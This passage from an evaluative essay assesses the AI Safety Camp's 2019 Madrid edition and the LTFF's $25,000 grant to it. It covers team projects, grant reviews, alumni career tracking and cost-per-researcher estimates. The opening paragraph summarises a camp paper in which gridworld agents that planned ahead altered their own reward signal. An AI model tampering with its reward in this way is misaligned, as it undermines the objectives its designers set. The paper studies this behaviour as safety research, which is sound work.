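They tested some of this in simulations on small grids, where stepping on a special tile let the agent alter itself. A simulation for the reward signal already existed, and they built three more, but none for tampering with beliefs. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently took the shortcut. They admit that their formal definition of a vulnerable agent may cover some desirable behaviour, such as an agent correcting its designer's mistake.

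This paper is a modest extension of existing research, which is what the organisers expected beginners to produce. Majha and colleagues finished it within seven weeks of the retreat, and it appeared at an AI safety workshop in Macao that August. Heidecke's plan for expert advice also seems to have worked here. The team members thank two alignment researchers, Tom Everitt and Vanessa Kosoy, for feedback on their topic proposal, and the paper builds heavily on Everitt's work. They also say they did major work on it at the camp, so the camp clearly deserves some of the credit.

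Two other teams wrote posts. One post was about debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue with each other and a human judges, and the other was about seeing what a learning agent pays attention to.

The fourth team is still active as Modeling Cooperation, which studies how competition between AI developers could lead them to neglect safety. *Modeling AI Competition Dynamics for Better Governance*, the group's recent funding appeal, reports more than $400,000 in grants over six years. Its main product is software for Intelligence Rising, a simulation game in which senior people from government, industry and academia play through an AI race. About 1,000 people have taken part over five years, but the software has supported the game for only the last two, and a separate organisation runs the workshops. The organisers list only one member of the group's current core team, Jonas Müller, as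 part of the original project. He leads its work on competition.

Modeling Cooperation is probably the grant's clearest success. It is the kind of lasting collaboration Heidecke hoped for, and its members won their first outside funding without any money from the LTFF, as far as the published lists show. It is much harder to know whether the workshops have changed any important decision.

Remmelt Ellen, who helped run AISC3, wrote during the fundraiser for the eleventh edition that he considered AISC3 and AISC4 the lowest-quality editions. He was burned out during AISC3, which the organisers ran across rooms in a Spanish hotel, and the pandemic forced them to move AISC4 online quickly. He added that both had very small budgets.

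Ellen was arguing for stable funding at the time, so he had a reason to connect low quality with low budgets. But the Madrid camp cost more per participant than either of the first two. His exhaustion is a more convincing explanation for the low quality, though funding to pay organisers might have reduced it. He was also criticising his own programme while asking people to donate to it, so his low opinion of AISC3 is probably sincere.

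### How the fund's other grants turned out

Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (June 2021) reviewed the LTFF's grants from November 2018 and April 2019. He searched for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum and judged what he found against what he thought the fund could have expected. He wanted to get most of the value of an evaluation in a fraction of the time, so he mostly did not contact the grantees.

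| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. He published only two individual verdicts, neither about the camp, because he worried that a mistaken one could hurt the person concerned. The camp's grant may be in the table or among the five he left out.

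The review therefore gives only a base rate. Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. Counting the six unclear grants as successes would raise that to 74%. Sempere described the success rate as 30 to 40%, which is closer to the share of money that went to successful grants. He found this a little disappointing but thought it might be about right for a fund taking risks in the hope of a few big successes.

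Sempere noticed that grantees did significantly better when they had done the same kind of work before, so the camp should perhaps have had better odds of success than the average grant. A quick search like his can find a grantee's videos or essays, but it is poorly suited to evaluating a camp, because a camp's main results are in the careers of people whose names the searcher may not know.

### How Arb Research tracked alumni

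In January 2024, Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research, a research consultancy, published an assessment of the camp that focused on participants' careers. The camp's organisers commissioned it for $10,000. Arb surveyed participants from all the camps, but only 24 replied, about 10% of them. Because so few replied, Arb also looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions. These editions were old enough for participants to have published since, and all three ran online, so differences in location would not affect the results. The Madrid participants could answer the survey, but Arb did not look up their careers.

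For the tracking, a new researcher was someone with no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards. The camp project and any follow-on work did not count. Holton and Yagudin then excluded people with research experience in AI or a related field before the camp, because they might well have entered AI safety anyway.

| Measure | People | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First publication came after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
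| As above, without prior research experience | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| As above, if it was pivotal for no one else | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Holton considered 7.9% the most reasonable figure and estimated with 70% confidence that 5–10% of participants become AI safety researchers because of the camp. The sample is small enough that, by a standard calculation, 8 people out of 101 is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, even if Arb classified everyone correctly. Another eight survey respondents said they were already heading towards alignment research but that the camp had nudged them.

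Holton had expected to find almost nobody whose path the camp had changed, but found several clear examples. The people who plausibly changed course include Fabien Roger, who went to Redwood Research, and Alex Mallen, who went to EleutherAI. Both organizations do AI safety research.

Removing experienced researchers is a crude way to estimate the camp's counterfactual effect, because many of the remaining beginners had probably also made up their minds before they applied. Holton and Yagudin acknowledge this problem but did not track rejected applicants for comparison.

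The method can also miss real effects. If Arb had applied its definition to Madrid, Müller's years of work at Modeling Cooperation would not have counted, because they followed from his camp project. The definition also does not count people who would have entered the field anyway but did so sooner. In the comments, a representative of MATS, the mentored research programme, said that speeding people up was a large part of its impact. Ariel Gil, a camp alumnus whose AI Standards Lab began as a camp project, told Ellen that without the camp he would have started full-time work in the field at least a year later.

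### The cost per new researcher

Holton and Yagudin calculated the cost of a new researcher by dividing the camp's annual budget by the number of people it converts:

cost per researcher = budget ÷ (participants × conversion rate).

The estimate assumed 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, as the organisers had proposed. Each researcher would cost $12,000 with the low budget and a 5% conversion rate, or $30,000 with the high budget and a 10% rate. The organisers had quoted both figures as a preliminary result while fundraising, and they did not change in the published version. The full range is wider, from $6,000 per researcher with the low budget and a 10% rate to $60,000 with the high budget and a 5% rate.

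The calculation also combines conversion rates from one period with budgets from another. The three camps that Arb tracked had about 34 people each, and a smaller share of participants might become researchers at a camp three times that size. Ellen later reported that the tenth edition cost $189,000, which is within the range Arb assumed. With Arb's other assumptions, that comes to $19,000 to $38,000 per researcher.

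Holton and Yagudin compared their figure with the roughly $53,000 a year that the LTFF paid people to learn research skills. The camp looks very cheap by comparison, but it is usually only a first step. One commenter described going from the camp to two rounds of MATS and then to grants for independent research. Other funders paid for those steps. If each programme counts the same person as its own new researcher, they will all look cheaper than they are. Holton agreed that the programmes complement each other and that their costs are not directly comparable.

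### Objections to the assessment

The most obvious objection to the report is that the camp paid for it. Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are also alumni of the camp, and the organisers could comment on a draft. Critics on LessWrong argued that people rarely publish harsh findings about a client, even if they don't expect to work for that client again. Linsefors replied that it was a one-off payment and that she had wanted to test her own beliefs about the camp. Leech had left the job to Holton, who had no connection to the camp. Ellen still accepted that readers should treat the report with some scepticism.

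They probably should, especially where Arb had to use judgement, as when it decided which eight of the 21 new authors had really changed course and chose Leech himself as the typical survey respondent for whom the camp had been pivotal. But Arb disclosed the conflict and did not use the most flattering number it had.

People who liked or hated the camp were more likely to answer the survey, so Holton relied on the tracking, which did not require anyone to reply.

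Thomas Kwa objected that only two of the papers the organisers cited in their appeal were from after 2021, and that neither had appeared at a top conference. Ellen answered that the camp aims to train people, not to produce prestigious publications, and Linsefors pointed out that alumni had written many later papers that the list left out. Another former participant noted that the list had only eight papers, so there was no obvious decline. These are good replies, and the camp's later editions have added more papers. But if papers are a poor measure of a camp, the wireheading paper is little evidence in favour of AISC3.

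Kwa's other criticism, which is harder to answer, was that a few people do most of the valuable research, as Habryka had also thought in 2019. This would make the number of new researchers a poor measure. Linsefors agreed that this mattered. She thought some alumni had been very successful but was less sure how they would have done without the camp, and she had asked Arb to interview them for a second report. Holton and Yagudin thought judging the quality of anyone's research was too difficult, so they did not try.

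In the comments, a reader suggested comparing the camp with a model from the Center for AI Safety that measures programmes in quality-adjusted years of research. Holton assumed that each new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten good years of work, which gives 333 years per $1 million. Another commenter pointed out that the model discounts future work by 20% a year and counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. Holton roughly corrected for this, and his estimate fell to about 75 for the same number of researchers. He added that a three-year delay before people start work would halve that figure.

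Holton and Yagudin also assumed that the camp does not harm its participants or the field. Habryka's main reservations in 2019 were about such harm, so the cost per researcher does not resolve them. The survey is slightly reassuring because very few respondents reported bad experiences, mostly with frustrating projects or poor team organisation. But people who had a terrible time may not have replied, and conflict is probably less serious in an online camp than when people share a hotel.

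### Jobs, organisations and follow-on grants

By early 2025 the organisers knew of alumni who had taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded ten organisations. Ellen lists positions at Redwood Research, Apollo Research, Conjecture and many smaller groups, and says that Arb Research, AI Safety Support and AI Standards Lab came out of conversations at the camp. The list does not show which edition people attended or whether they would have got the jobs anyway. The organisers regret some of the listed jobs. They consider work at OpenAI harmful on balance and are seriously concerned about jobs at other companies trying to build human-level AI.

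Projects that began at the camp went on to receive about $1.4 million in grants, by Ellen's count. Some of this funding is not independent approval. The LTFF had already backed the camp, so the roughly $179,000 it gave (13%) largely reflects an opinion it already held. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has also supported the camp directly, gave about half. And $305,000 of the total went to a project Ellen leads, on why advanced AI might be impossible to control.

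The Madrid camp does fairly well on this measure. Modeling Cooperation accounts for $240,000 of the total, all from funders other than the LTFF, and has more recently reported a higher figure. The list includes no follow-on grants for the other eight teams.

Evidence from the last two years comes mostly from the organisers. AI Safety Camp reports that projects in the tenth edition, in early 2025, led to published papers and follow-up grants and helped some people move into full-time safety work. In its 2026 appeal, the camp quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls it the gold standard for this kind of programme "by all accounts", but he was passing on other people's opinions. Lucius Bushnaq, the alumnus whose work on modularity the LTFF funded, gave $5,500 of his own money to the eleventh edition because he thought the camp's track record was very good. This is a more costly endorsement,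 but it comes from one of the camp's most successful alumni. Nobody appears to have repeated Arb's tracking for these later camps.

### What $25,000 may have bought

If each new researcher cost $12,000 to $30,000, the LTFF's $25,000 would have produced 0.8 to 2.1 new researchers. Arb's full range of $6,000 to $60,000 per researcher gives 0.4 to 4.2.

If 5–10% of the 28 participants became researchers because of the camp, that would be 1.4 to 2.8 people, at a cost to the fund of roughly $9,000 to $18,000 each. This is lower than Arb's middle estimate mainly because volunteers ran the Madrid camp for free. Even if these rates are right, the chance that nobody became a researcher because of the camp would be about 24% at the lower rate and 5% at the higher one.

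But the rates may not apply to AISC3, because Arb measured them on online camps held in later years. A retreat could well have a stronger effect. In a comment on the assessment, one former participant wrote that the camp had mainly given them the confidence to try research, and guessed that this works 20 times better in person. There were also fewer other ways into the field in 2019, so the camp may have mattered more to the people who went.

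But other differences are reasons to expect less from AISC3. Holton thought the early camps probably attracted people who were already more committed, because AI safety was less well known, and some of the Madrid participants had been to a camp before. Such people were more likely to become researchers anyway. Ellen also had a low opinion of AISC3, but perhaps this should lower expectations only a little, because AISC4, the other edition he thought was poor, is one of the three that Arb tracked.
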